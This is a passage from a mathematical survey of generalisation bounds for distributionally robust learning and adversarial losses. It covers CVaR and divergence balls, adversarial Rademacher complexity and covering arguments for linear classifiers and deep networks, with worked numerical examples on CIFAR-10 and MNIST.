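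Gao extends this to losses such as the hinge loss by using a localised Rademacher complexity, which covers only predictors whose Lipschitz constant is below a given level. For linear predictors, this complexity is proportional to the level. Predictors that vary little therefore have small sampling errors, which match the small increase in their loss from the ball. With inputs and weight vectors of length at most 1, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.064 and the extra term is 0.00012.

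Le and Malick's theorem does not benefit from the limit on the norm in this way, because it measures the distance between two losses by their largest difference over the whole data space. For linear predictors on the unit ball, this distance is the Euclidean distance between the weight vectors. A ball in $p$ dimensions contains at least $(1/t)^p$ vectors that are $t$ apart, so the entropy is of order $\sqrt p$ even with all lengths at most 1. For the hinge loss with 3,072 coordinates and 50,000 examples, the radius is at least 21, although no two inputs are more than 2 apart.

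Gao also claims a dimension-independent radius for kernel predictors, which can have any number of coefficients. The result requires the average squared slope of every predictor to be at least a constant $\zeta>0$ times its squared norm in the kernel space. No such constant exists in an infinite-dimensional space with bounded slopes. With the Gaussian kernel, for example, a function's norm grows much faster than its slope as the function oscillates more rapidly. The assumption therefore limits the number of independent features, and adding features can lower $\zeta$ and increase the radius.

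### Depth, width and recent work on networks

The entropy of a deep network grows with its depth as well as its number of weights. Suppose each of $D$ weight matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of up to $s>1$. As in the norm-based bounds, later layers can amplify a change in one matrix, by a factor of up to $s^{D-1}$ in this case, so a cover of the class needs a much finer grid over the weights. This adds about $pD\log s$ to the logarithm of the covering number and raises the estimate of $\mathcal I$ from order $\sqrt p$ to order $\sqrt{pD}$. With $s=2$ and 18 layers, the additional factor of $\sqrt{D\log s}$ is about 3.5. If every layer has width $h$, then $p$ is about $Dh^2$ and the radius is of order $Dh/\sqrt n$. The VC dimension of a ReLU network, roughly $pD$, gives the same dependence on $p$ and $D$.

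Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis (2025), in *DRO-Augment Framework*, study a cheaper substitute for the robust loss. A shift of length $r$ raises the loss at a point by about $r$ times the length of its gradient, so they add a penalty on the gradient to the training loss:

$$\hat L_n(f)+\frac rn\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x\ell(f,z_i)\|.$$

They compare the true adversarial loss of the trained network with the lowest one achievable by any function with $s$ bounded derivatives. With high probability, the difference is at most a constant times

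$$\sqrt{\frac{(U+\log U)\log n}{n}}+U^{-s/d}+r\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}+r^2,$$

where $U$ is the number of active weights. For 11.2 million active weights and 50,000 examples, the first term is about 49. The best choice of $U$ is far smaller than $n$ and gives a rate of $(\log n/n)^{s/(2s+d)}$, apart from the terms with $r$. The data dimension is therefore back as well. The theorem also requires $s>d/2$, which for CIFAR-10 means more than 1,536 derivatives, and its constant depends on both $s$ and $d$. The depth disappears from the formula only because the theorem prescribes it.

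Hu and colleagues added the penalty to NoisyMix, a method that trains on blended and noisy images. Under attacks with pixel changes of up to 8/255, it raised the accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 from 72.8% to 80.9% on MNIST, and from 28.7% to 33.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. These networks use ordinary ReLU activations, while the theorem covers sparse networks that square the output of each ReLU.

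In *Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness*, Akman, Saldi and Yüksel (2026) treat the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, as successive steps of a control problem, with the weights as the controls. After rounding the states and weights to a finite grid, they bound the Wasserstein distance between the sampled and true distributions and use a Lipschitz estimate to convert it into a bound on the excess loss. A further term covers the rounding error. They also prove that weights chosen to withstand an adversary in a Wasserstein ball have the same generalisation bounds as weights chosen by minimising the training loss. Both results concern training by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last layer, rather than the gradient descent that engineers use for real transformers.

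## Losses that reweight the training data

In a $\phi$-divergence ball, an adversary can change how much each training point counts, but can't move the points as it can in a Wasserstein ball. This reweighting is meant to protect rare groups. A speech recogniser can have a good average loss and still fail speakers with an uncommon accent, because they barely affect the average. Raising the weight of high-loss examples protects these speakers even if nobody has recorded which speakers have the accent.

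Unlike the KL ball in the holistic robust loss, the balls in this section cannot add new points.

### The mean of the worst losses

The simplest loss of this kind is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on five training examples. The ordinary training loss is 0.46. With $\alpha=0.4$ only the worst two examples count, and the CVaR is 0.8.

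To see this as a robust loss, give each example a weight of $1/5$ and let an adversary raise any weight to at most $1/(n\alpha)=1/2$. The adversary does best by putting half the weight on each of the two largest losses. With $\alpha=0.5$ the cap is 0.4, so the weights on the three largest losses are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the CVaR is 0.72. (Some papers count from the other end: Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, write $\alpha=0.9$ for the worst 10%.)

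For the true distribution $P$, the cap limits the density ratio $dQ/dP$ to at most $1/\alpha$. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) points out that the distributions $Q$ that satisfy this are the subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of $P$. If the true CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 0.3, then every group containing at least 10% of the population has an average loss of at most 0.3, including groups that nobody has checked.

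For a loss that counts mistakes, the CVaR adds no information beyond the error rate. A model with error rate $e$ has a CVaR of $\min(1,e/\alpha)$, because all the mistakes might fall in one group. An overall error rate of 5% therefore guarantees only that the error rate is at most 50% in any group that makes up 10% of the data.

### From a search over weights to a single number

Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$, and write $(x)_+$ for $\max(x,0)$. For any allowed weights $q_i$ and any threshold $\eta$,

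$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\eta+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta)\ \le\ \eta+\frac1{n\alpha}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+,$$

since dropping the negative terms and raising the other weights to the cap can only increase the sum. Every $\eta$ thus gives an upper bound on the CVaR. The bound is exact when the adversary's best weights are at the cap for losses above $\eta$ and zero for losses below it, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_n(f)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1{n\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big\}.$$

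In the example with $\alpha=0.4$, a threshold of 0.7 gives $0.7+0.5\times0.2=0.8$, which is the correct value, and a threshold of 0.2 gives 0.9. The best threshold is the loss that separates the worst fraction from the rest.

Other divergences need a second number, $\lambda$, for the limit on the radius $r$. The general dual form, which Duchi and Namkoong take from Shapiro, is

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\ \eta}\Big\{\eta+\lambda r+\mathbb E\Big[\lambda\,\phi^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},\qquad\phi^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-\phi(t)\}.$$

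For the Cressie–Read divergences, $\phi_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}$ with $k>1$, one can solve for $\lambda$ and is left with a single number again:

$$L_{k,r}(f)=\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+c\,\big(\mathbb E\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]\big)^{1/k_*}\Big\},\qquad c=(1+k(k-1)r)^{1/k},\quad k_*=\frac k{k-1}.$$

The density ratio $t$ averages 1, so the ball consists of the reweightings with $\mathbb E[t^k]\le c^k$, and one direction then follows from Hölder's inequality. Setting $k=2$ gives half the $\chi^2$-divergence of the first section, and $k\to1$ gives the KL divergence. CVaR has the same form with $k_*=1$ and $c=1/\alpha$.

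A $\chi^2$ ball produces less extreme weights than CVaR. With $k=2$ and $r=0.25$, the five examples receive 3%, 8%, 17%, 31% and 41% of the weight, and the robust loss is 0.67, which equals the mean of the losses plus $\sqrt{2r}$ times their standard deviation. *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) shows that the robust loss for $k=2$ never exceeds this sum.

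### One more number to cover

The dual form makes uniform convergence easy to analyse. Take the threshold that is best for the training sample and use it for the true distribution as well. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then for every model

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(f)-\mathrm{CVaR}_n(f)\le\frac1\alpha\sup_{0\le\eta\le1}\Big(\mathbb E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary generalisation gap for a class with one extra parameter. If $(1/u)^p$ balls cover the losses of a class with $p$ weights, about $(1/u)^{p+1}$ balls cover the enlarged class. For ResNet-18, the robust loss adds one parameter to the existing 11.2 million.

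Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, prove the corresponding result for Rademacher complexity. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all models at once,

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}(f)-\mathrm{CVaR}_n(f)\big|\le\frac1\alpha\left(2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)+\frac{2+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)$ is the expected complexity of the original losses. The threshold accounts for the $2/\sqrt n$, which is 0.009 at $n=50{,}000$ before the division by $\alpha$. It is so cheap because the random signs multiply it by their average, which is only about $1/\sqrt n$. Mandi and colleagues recently used the same dual to bound the CVaR of regret, the cost of acting on a wrong prediction.

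The bound still depends on the complexity of the class, though, and a better proof could not remove this dependence. As the memorising classifier showed, no reweighting of the training points can reveal memorisation.

Lee and colleagues saw overfitting when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to minimise the CVaR of each minibatch. After about 40 passes through the data, its test CVaR was worse than that of a network trained in the ordinary way. Penalising the standard deviation of the losses was much more stable and, at the best point in training, worked about as well as minimising CVaR or better.

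The factor $1/\alpha$ is partly an artefact. At the best threshold only a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses are above $\eta$, so the standard deviation of $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is at most $\sqrt\alpha$. For a single model with losses between 0 and 1, the sampling error of the CVaR is then about $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, not $1/(\alpha\sqrt n)$. Without an upper limit on the losses, one rare and enormous loss can make the full factor necessary. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove this for losses with a bounded moment of order $1+\lambda$, where $0<\lambda<1$. Their upper bound on the excess CVaR is of order

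$$\frac1\alpha\left(\frac{v\log n+\log(1/\delta)}n\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)},$$

where $v$ is the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. For $\lambda=0.5$ the rate is only $n^{-1/3}$, and $v$ normally grows with the number of weights.

### How the bounds worsen as the ball grows

Duchi and Namkoong cover the whole Cressie–Read family. For one fixed model with losses between 0 and 1 and $n\ge\max(k,3)$, the true and training robust losses differ, with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$, by at most

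$$10\,n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}\,c^2\max\Big(\frac c{c-1},2\Big)\Big(\frac1k+\sqrt{t+2\log n}\Big).$$

Increasing the ball's radius $r$ raises the constant $c$ but does not change the rate. For $k=2$, $c^2 = 1+2r$. Decreasing $k$ also enlarges the ball, because the divergence penalises large density ratios less, and below $k=2$ this slows the rate.

The table shows why, giving the true robust error at $r=0.5$ for a model that is wrong on one input in 100,000. There is a 61% chance that a training sample of 50,000 inputs contains none that the model gets wrong, in which case the robust training error is zero.

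| $k$ | Rate | Rate at $n=50{,}000$ | True robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.0045 | 0.03% |
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.0045 | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 0.027 | 1.2% |
| 1.25 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 0.11 | 2.6% |

An adversary can raise an event of probability $1/n$ to a probability of order $n^{-1/k_*}$, so any method whose training sample does not contain the event can have an error of about that size. Duchi and Namkoong prove that their rates are the best possible in $n$, up to logarithmic factors.

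Divergences that grow only linearly have no such rate. With total variation and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of any possible mistake, however rare, by 10 percentage points. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with ϕ-divergences*, proves that the number of examples needed grows like one over the probability of the rare event. Li recovers a bound that works for every $P$ by letting the ball include points that $P$ never produces. The adversary can then always use the worst point, so the learner no longer has to find out whether $P$ can produce it.

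Duchi and Namkoong extend their bound from a single model to a whole class by covering the set of losses, with the distance between two losses measured by their largest difference over all data points. For a loss that is Lipschitz in $p$ bounded weights, this replaces $t+2\log n$ by $t+2p\log(2n)$. The bound then grows like $\sqrt p$, and for $k\ge2$ it is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$ up to a logarithmic factor. The constants are also large. With $k=2$, $r=0.5$, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound for a single fixed model is 1.7. For a class with as many weights as ResNet-18, the bound on the excess robust loss is about 29,000, even if the factor for the size of the losses is 1.

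### Rademacher complexity for the same balls

Even a class with two parameters and a VC dimension of 2 can have no finite cover when distance is measured by the largest difference in loss. Zhou and Liu give the example of classifiers that answer "yes" inside an interval $[a,b]$ and "no" outside it. Any two different intervals disagree somewhere, so their mistake-counting losses are at distance 1.

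Their alternative uses the Rademacher complexity of the functions $(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}$. Call this class $\Psi$. For upper semicontinuous losses between 0 and 1 on a bounded data space, the excess robust loss of the trained model is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$2c\,\mathfrak R_n(\Psi)^{1/k_*}+\frac{3c^2}{c-1}\left(\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}\right)^{1/(2k_*)}.$$

The root comes from the dual form, where a sampling error of order $n^{-1/2}$ inside the expectation becomes one of order $n^{-1/(2k_*)}$ outside it. For $k=2$ this is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples instead of four times as many. The second term alone is 1.13 with $r=0.5$, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence.

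Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, do better for losses that count mistakes. The robust error is then a fixed increasing function of the ordinary error, so they study how much that function magnifies sampling error. For an excess robust error of $\epsilon$, the number of examples needed is of order

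$$\max\Big\{\frac1{\epsilon^2},\ \frac{r^{1/(k-1)}}{\epsilon^{\max(k_*,2)}}\Big\}\,\big(v+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

up to logarithms, where $v$ is the VC dimension. With $k=1.5$, $r=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, robustness multiplies the requirement by about 25, apart from constants. The formula returns to the ordinary one as $r$ goes to zero, whereas the bounds of Duchi and Namkoong and of Zhou and Liu blow up. Robustness multiplies the factor $v$ but does not replace it, and a matching lower bound rules out removing it.

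### When limits on the norms remove the parameter count

Zhou and Liu apply their theorem to three classes with bounded norms. However, they estimate $\mathfrak R_n(\Psi)$ using sup-norm covers, which reintroduces a dependence on the dimension. The table compares the growth of their complexity factor with the growth obtained by a direct calculation for the predictors. Inputs have length at most $X$.

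| Class | Limits | Growth of Zhou and Liu's factor | Direct bound on the complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $d$ weights | weight vector of length at most $W$ | $\sqrt d$ | $XW/\sqrt n$ |
| Gaussian kernel | kernel norm at most $B$ | faster than $d^{d/2}$ | $B/\sqrt n$ |
| One hidden layer, $m$ ReLU units | absolute output weights sum to at most $\Lambda$, each unit's input weights have length at most $\Omega$ | $m^{3/2}\sqrt d$ | $2X\Lambda\Omega/\sqrt n$ |

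(Their printed corollaries also give this factor half the exponent that the theorem implies.) For the network, the factor grows faster with width than the square root of the number of weights does.

The direct bounds contain neither $d$ nor $m$. The first follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz argument in the first section, which also works for the kernel. In the network, the output weights have a total size of at most $\Lambda$, so the network can match random signs at most $\Lambda$ times as well as its best single unit, however many units it has. A Lipschitz loss preserves these bounds up to a constant, as does the power $k_*$ on a bounded range.

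With norm limits, the robust bound thus does not depend on the parameter count if the limits stay fixed as the model grows, the loss is Lipschitz, and the proof bounds the complexity directly. For example, for linear classifiers with $X=W=1$, a hinge loss capped at 1, 50,000 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, the bound of Lee and colleagues limits the CVaR gap to 0.26 with 95% confidence, whether the model has ten weights or ten billion. For deep networks, the direct bounds contain the product of the layers' norms, so they have all the problems of the ordinary case.

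Zhou and Liu tested only linear classifiers, trained with the hinge loss on simulated data in which 10% of the labels were wrong. With larger $k$, the test loss fell faster as the sample size grew, as expected from both their rate and Duchi and Namkoong's, but with few examples a larger $k$ gave a higher loss. The generalisation gap grew when they raised the number of coordinates from 5 to 15 and 20 while keeping the length of the inputs about the same. This does not contradict the direct bound, because they did not limit the weights in this experiment. The gap shrank when they penalised the length of the weight vector.

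### Inputs that the data cannot contain

Even with unlimited data, every distribution in a $\phi$-divergence ball around $P$ assigns zero probability to any event that has zero probability under $P$. If the new test data come from a camera whose images could not have occurred in training, their distribution has infinite divergence from $P$, so no ball of finite radius contains it. The same is true if an attacker's perturbations produce images outside the original population.

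An experiment by Duchi and Namkoong shows the difference. They replaced between 0% and 10% of the handwritten digits in MNIST with typed ones, trained a linear classifier on features from a small neural network, and tested it on typed digits. The robust version used $k=2$ and a divergence ball of radius 50. A group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the population has a divergence of $(1/\alpha-1)/2$ from the whole, so the ball contains the distribution of typed digits only if they make up at least about 1% of the population.

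| Typed digits in training | Their divergence | Error on typed digits, ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 499.5 | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 49.5 | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 2.10% | 0.61% |

With no typed digits in training, robust training made little difference overall, and on the digit 6 it raised the error from 35.6% to 38.4%. When 10% of the training digits were typed, it removed more than two thirds of the errors and raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points. This improvement is an empirical result. At this radius and with 60,000 examples, the theorem's bound for a single model is about 46, which guarantees nothing because the losses are at most 1.

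Even if the test distribution is inside the ball, robust training may produce the same classifier as ordinary training. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that if the loss counts mistakes, the robust and ordinary losses rank classifiers in the same order, except where the robust loss has reached 1. Minimising the robust error then selects a classifier that is also best for the original distribution. Training on a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss can change the classifier, as it did for the digits, but they show that for models with a single output this amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss. They propose restricting the adversary to shifts with a known structure, which requires some knowledge of how the test data will differ.

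## Rademacher and covering arguments for adversarial losses

Moving the training points can reveal memorisation that reweighting them does not, and the adversarial loss is the simplest loss that moves them. The adversarial Rademacher complexity controls its generalisation gap, so the question is how much an attacker can raise the complexity of a class. Yin and colleagues answered this question for linear classifiers, up to a constant factor. For deep networks, the bounds so far either grow with the number of weights or contain a term that does not shrink with more data.

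### Linear classifiers

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. The margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive when the prediction is right. As in the example of the adversary shift, an attacker who can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The lowest margin is therefore

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}y\langle w,x'\rangle=y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

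If a loss decreases as the margin rises, the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss at the worst-case margin, which is the smallest margin over the allowed perturbations. If the loss is also 1-Lipschitz in the margin, the complexity of the class of adversarial losses is at most that of the class $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ of worst-case margins.

Yin and colleagues compare $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ with the class $\mathcal F$ of ordinary predictions. They limit the weights by $\|w\|_s\le W$, where $\|w\|_s=(\sum_j|w_j|^s)^{1/s}$, and define $q$ by $1/s+1/q=1$. For some constant $c$ between 0 and 1,

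$$\max\Big\{\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F),\ c\,\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big\}\ \le\ \hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ \le\ \hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The extra term comes from the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is the same for every training example. The random signs therefore multiply it by their average, which is about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. The largest possible $\|w\|_1$ is $Wd^{1/q}$, attained when all the weights are equal. The lower bound shows that an attack never reduces the complexity and that no better proof could remove the dependence on $d$.

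The published proof contains a minor error. It shows that the best weights must have certain signs, but then takes a supremum without imposing this condition, which overestimates the complexity. The theorem still holds after the correction, which halves the extra term in the upper bound.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each. With $W=1$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the extra term is 0.0078 if $W$ limits the Euclidean length of $w$. If $W$ limits the sum of the absolute weights, $d^{1/q}$ is 1 and the extra term is 0.00014, but this limit is stricter. A vector of Euclidean length 1 with equal weights on all coordinates has absolute weights that add up to 55.4, and raising the $\ell_1$ limit to 55.4 brings the extra term back to 0.0078. The $\ell_1$ limit helps only if a good classifier can rely on a few pixels.

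The factor $\sqrt d$ appears in the Euclidean case because the attacker's limit applies to each pixel, while the limit on the weights is Euclidean. A change of 8/255 in every pixel has a Euclidean length of 1.74, and 1.74 divided by $\sqrt n$ is 0.0078. Awasthi and colleagues, whose result Chu restates, extended the upper bound to attacks limited in any $r$-norm. If the weights are limited in $s$-norm, the dimension factor disappears whenever $1/r+1/s\ge1$, which includes the case where both limits are Euclidean.

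A VC bound cannot explain why robust models generalise worse. Yin and colleagues cite a result of Cullina and colleagues that the VC dimension of binary linear classifiers does not increase under attack, so it is of order $d$ with or without an attacker.

With $K$ classes and a margin of $\gamma$, the extra term in the bound on the adversarial error grows to

$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon W K^{3/2}d^{1/q}}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

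For ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and the other values as before, this is 0.49 with a Euclidean limit on each class's weights and 0.009 with an $\ell_1$ limit. Yin and colleagues give no matching lower bound here, so the factor $K^{3/2}$ may be an artifact of the proof.

### The same digits at three resolutions

Yin and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST with linear classifiers, using only 1,000 training images to make the gap between adversarial training and test error easy to see. Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values narrowed this gap, and a stronger penalty narrowed it further.

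To test the effect of dimension, they made two more versions of the images. For the smaller version, with 196 pixels instead of 784, they merged each block of four pixels into one whose value was the square root of the sum of their squares. For the larger version, with 3,136 pixels, they replaced each pixel with four pixels of half the brightness. Both changes kept each image's Euclidean length the same. The gap grew with the number of pixels.

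The larger images are harder even though they contain no new information. Suppose a linear classifier spreads a total weight of $u$ over the four copies of a pixel with brightness $a$. The copies contribute $ua/2$ to the score, and the attacker can change this by $u\varepsilon$. On the original image, a weight of $u/2$ makes the same contribution, but the attacker can change it by only $u\varepsilon/2$. For a linear classifier, enlarging the images this way is therefore exactly equivalent to doubling $\varepsilon$.

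Higher-resolution photographs would behave differently, because adding pixels does not dim each one. The Euclidean lengths of the image and the attack then grow together, so the bound on the ordinary complexity, $XW/\sqrt n$, grows by the same factor as the extra term.

### Why layer-by-layer proofs break

Networks inherit the dependence on $d$. Suppose that every input has Euclidean length $X$, and consider all ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most $r$. Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity of their worst-case margins is at least

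$$c\,r\,\frac{X+\varepsilon\sqrt d}{\sqrt n}$$

for some constant $c$. By contrast, the dimension appears only in a logarithm in the norm-based margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues for ordinary losses. The $\ell_1$ penalty also helped a real network: it narrowed the adversarial gap on MNIST for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

Upper bounds are harder to prove. The layer-by-layer proofs by Golowich et al. and Bartlett et al. treat the inputs to each layer as fixed. Both proofs fail for adversarial losses because the worst perturbation depends on all the weights, including those in later layers.

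The problem already arises in a network with two weights. Let the score be $v\max(ux,0)$ with $u=1$, and take the input $x=1$ with label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The attacker moves the input down to 0.5 if $v=1$ and up to 1.5 if $v=-1$. The second layer's input therefore depends on its own weight $v$, so a proof cannot cover that layer over a fixed set of inputs.

For two-layer networks, Awasthi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by analysing the best attack directly. Xiao and colleagues report that the resulting bound contains $\sqrt{hd}$, where $h$ is the number of hidden units and $hd$ is the number of weights in the first layer. The bound therefore depends on the number of weights even for two layers.

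Other work replaces the adversarial loss with an upper bound that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh, whose *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* is the source of the $W_\infty$ identity in the first section, transform the network into a tree of simpler functions. The tree's ordinary loss is at least the original network's adversarial loss. Yin and colleagues treat networks with one hidden layer and use a semidefinite relaxation, a convex problem that gives an upper limit on the damage an attack can do. Their extra term is $2\varepsilon b_1b_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, where $b_1$ is the sum of all absolute weights in the first layer and $b_2$ is the sum of the lengths of the second layer's weight vectors, one per class. This term does not contain $d$, but $b_1$ usually grows with the width of the layer.

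Gao and Wang use the loss after an attack with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the input in a single step along the gradient. They must assume that the gradient always has length at least $\kappa$, for some $\kappa>0$, and their bound grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches zero.

Xiao and colleagues object that none of these results bounds the gap between the true and training adversarial losses. This omission matters for explaining robust overfitting but matters less for a certificate, because the first two substitutes are never below the adversarial loss, so an upper bound on either also bounds the adversarial loss. A bound on the FGSM loss does not, since a single step can miss the worst perturbation.

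### One input for two networks

Xiao and colleagues found a way to cover the adversarial losses of deep networks without knowing where the worst perturbations are. Suppose that, on one training example, an attacker can raise the loss of one network to at most 0.9 and that of another to at most 0.6. Let $\bar x$ be the perturbed input where the first network's loss is 0.9. The second network's loss at $\bar x$ is at most 0.6, so the two ordinary losses differ there by at least 0.3, which is the difference between the two adversarial losses.

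The same argument works for any two losses $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that are continuous in the input. If $\tilde\ell_1$ and $\tilde\ell_2$ are the adversarial versions, some allowed $\bar x$ satisfies

$$|\tilde\ell_1(x,y)-\tilde\ell_2(x,y)|\ \le\ |\ell_1(\bar x,y)-\ell_2(\bar x,y)| .$$

Xiao and colleagues call $\bar x$ an intermediate adversarial example. Since $\bar x$ depends on the pair of networks, one still cannot cover the layers on a fixed set of inputs. But if two networks have similar losses at *every* allowed input, their adversarial losses are similar too.

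Networks with similar weights have this property. Let $F_j$ be the limit on the Frobenius norm of layer $j$, and let $X$ now be the largest Euclidean length of any training input. An attacked input has length at most $X+\varepsilon$ if the attack is also Euclidean. Now replace the layers of one network with those of the other, one at a time. If the two matrices in layer $j$ differ by $\delta_j$ in Frobenius norm, replacing this layer changes the output by at most

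$$\delta_j\,(X+\varepsilon)\prod_{k\ne j}F_k ,$$

because each of the other layers stretches its input by at most its own norm. The total change is at most the sum of these amounts, whatever the input.

It is therefore enough to cover each layer's set of matrices separately. For a matrix with $m$ entries, $(3F_j/\delta_j)^m$ balls of radius $\delta_j$ suffice. The size of the cover for the whole network is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is proportional to the total number of weights, $p$, apart from the logarithmic factors. Dudley's integral then gives, for networks with a single output and $D\ge2$ layers,

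$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\ \le\ 24\,(X+\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{p\log(3D)}{n}}\ \prod_{j=1}^DF_j .$$

This assumes that neither the activation function nor the loss magnifies differences. If every layer has width $h$, then $p$ is about $Dh^2$, and the bound takes the form in which Xiao and colleagues summarise it, of order

$$\frac{(X+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{D\log D}}{\sqrt n}\prod_{j=1}^DF_j .$$

If the attacker's limit applies to each pixel, the theorem measures inputs by their largest coordinate, and the bound gains a factor of $\sqrt d$ from converting that measure into a Euclidean length. A second version, which limits the sum of the absolute weights into each unit instead of the Frobenius norms, has no factor of $\sqrt d$ for any of these attacks. This fits the advice of Yin and colleagues to control $\ell_1$ norms. For several classes with margin $\gamma$, the constant becomes $48/\gamma$.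 The number of classes $K$ then affects the bound only through the size and norm of the last layer, whereas the bound for linear classifiers had a separate factor of $K^{3/2}$.

### The number of weights comes back

According to Xiao and colleagues, this was the first bound on the adversarial complexity of deep networks, but it still depends on the dimension of the model class. The width $h$ appears in the summary because the proof counts the weights. Xiao and colleagues call the bound comparable to Bartlett and colleagues' bound for ordinary losses, in which the corresponding factor lies between $D^{3/2}$ and $D^{3/2}h$. However, that factor reaches $D^{3/2}h$ only for the least favourable weight matrices, whereas the new bound contains $h$ for all weight matrices.

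Suppose a fully connected network has 18 layers and 11.2 million weights, the same as ResNet-18, and that $X+\varepsilon$ and every norm equal 1. With 50,000 examples, the bound on the adversarial complexity is about 717. The corresponding bound of Golowich and colleagues for ordinary losses is 0.027.

A value of 717 is also far worse than a trivial bound. The absolute value of the network's score is at most $(X+\varepsilon)\prod_jF_j$, which is 1 here, so the complexity is also at most 1. Both bounds are proportional to the product of the norms, so the norms don't affect which is smaller. The theorem's bound is smaller only if $n>576\,p\log(3D)$, which is about 2,300 examples per weight with 18 layers and more than 1,000 with two.

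Some of the looseness is easy to remove by replacing the Frobenius norms in the proof with spectral norms. The same steps still work, and spectral norms are often far smaller, as they are for a layer that only copies its input.

The product of norms can also move inside the logarithm if the loss lies between 0 and 1. Dudley's integral then stops at $u=1/2$, and the product affects only how fine the cover has to be:

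$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\le12\sqrt{\frac pn}\int_0^{1/2}\sqrt{\log\frac{3D\,(X+\varepsilon)\prod_jF_j}{u}}\;du .$$

If every norm in the example is 2 instead of 1, this version gives a bound of about 380, and the original gives about 190 million. Both are useless for a loss that never exceeds 1, because the factor $\sqrt{p/n}$ remains.

*Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) gives a bound with a similar logarithm for networks that reconstruct a signal, such as a medical scan, from incomplete and noisy measurements. Each layer is modelled on one step of a classical algorithm, and all layers share one matrix. The bound on the adversarial generalisation error is of order $\sqrt{ND\log(1+\varepsilon)}$, leaving out the sample size, where $N$ is the number of rows in the matrix and $D$ the number of layers. The attack is a single gradient step of Euclidean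 length at most $\varepsilon$. Kouni assumes, as Gao and Wang do, that the gradient never gets too short, and proves that the attacked output then changes smoothly with the weights. In the experiments, networks whose matrix had more rows resisted strong attacks better, although the bound grows with $N$.

Counting perturbations instead does not help. Attias and colleagues bound the adversarial gap when each input has only $k$ possible perturbed versions, but Xiao and colleagues point out that this bound grows with $k$. If each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, $k$ can be as large as $17^{3072}$, or about $10^{3780}$.

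The upper bound may not need to depend on the number of weights, $p$. For a linear activation function and a suitable data set, Xiao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $(X+\varepsilon)\prod_jF_j/\sqrt n$ under Euclidean attacks. This matches their upper bound except for the factor $\sqrt{p\log(3D)}$, and the true complexity could lie anywhere between the two.

### Weight norms after adversarial training

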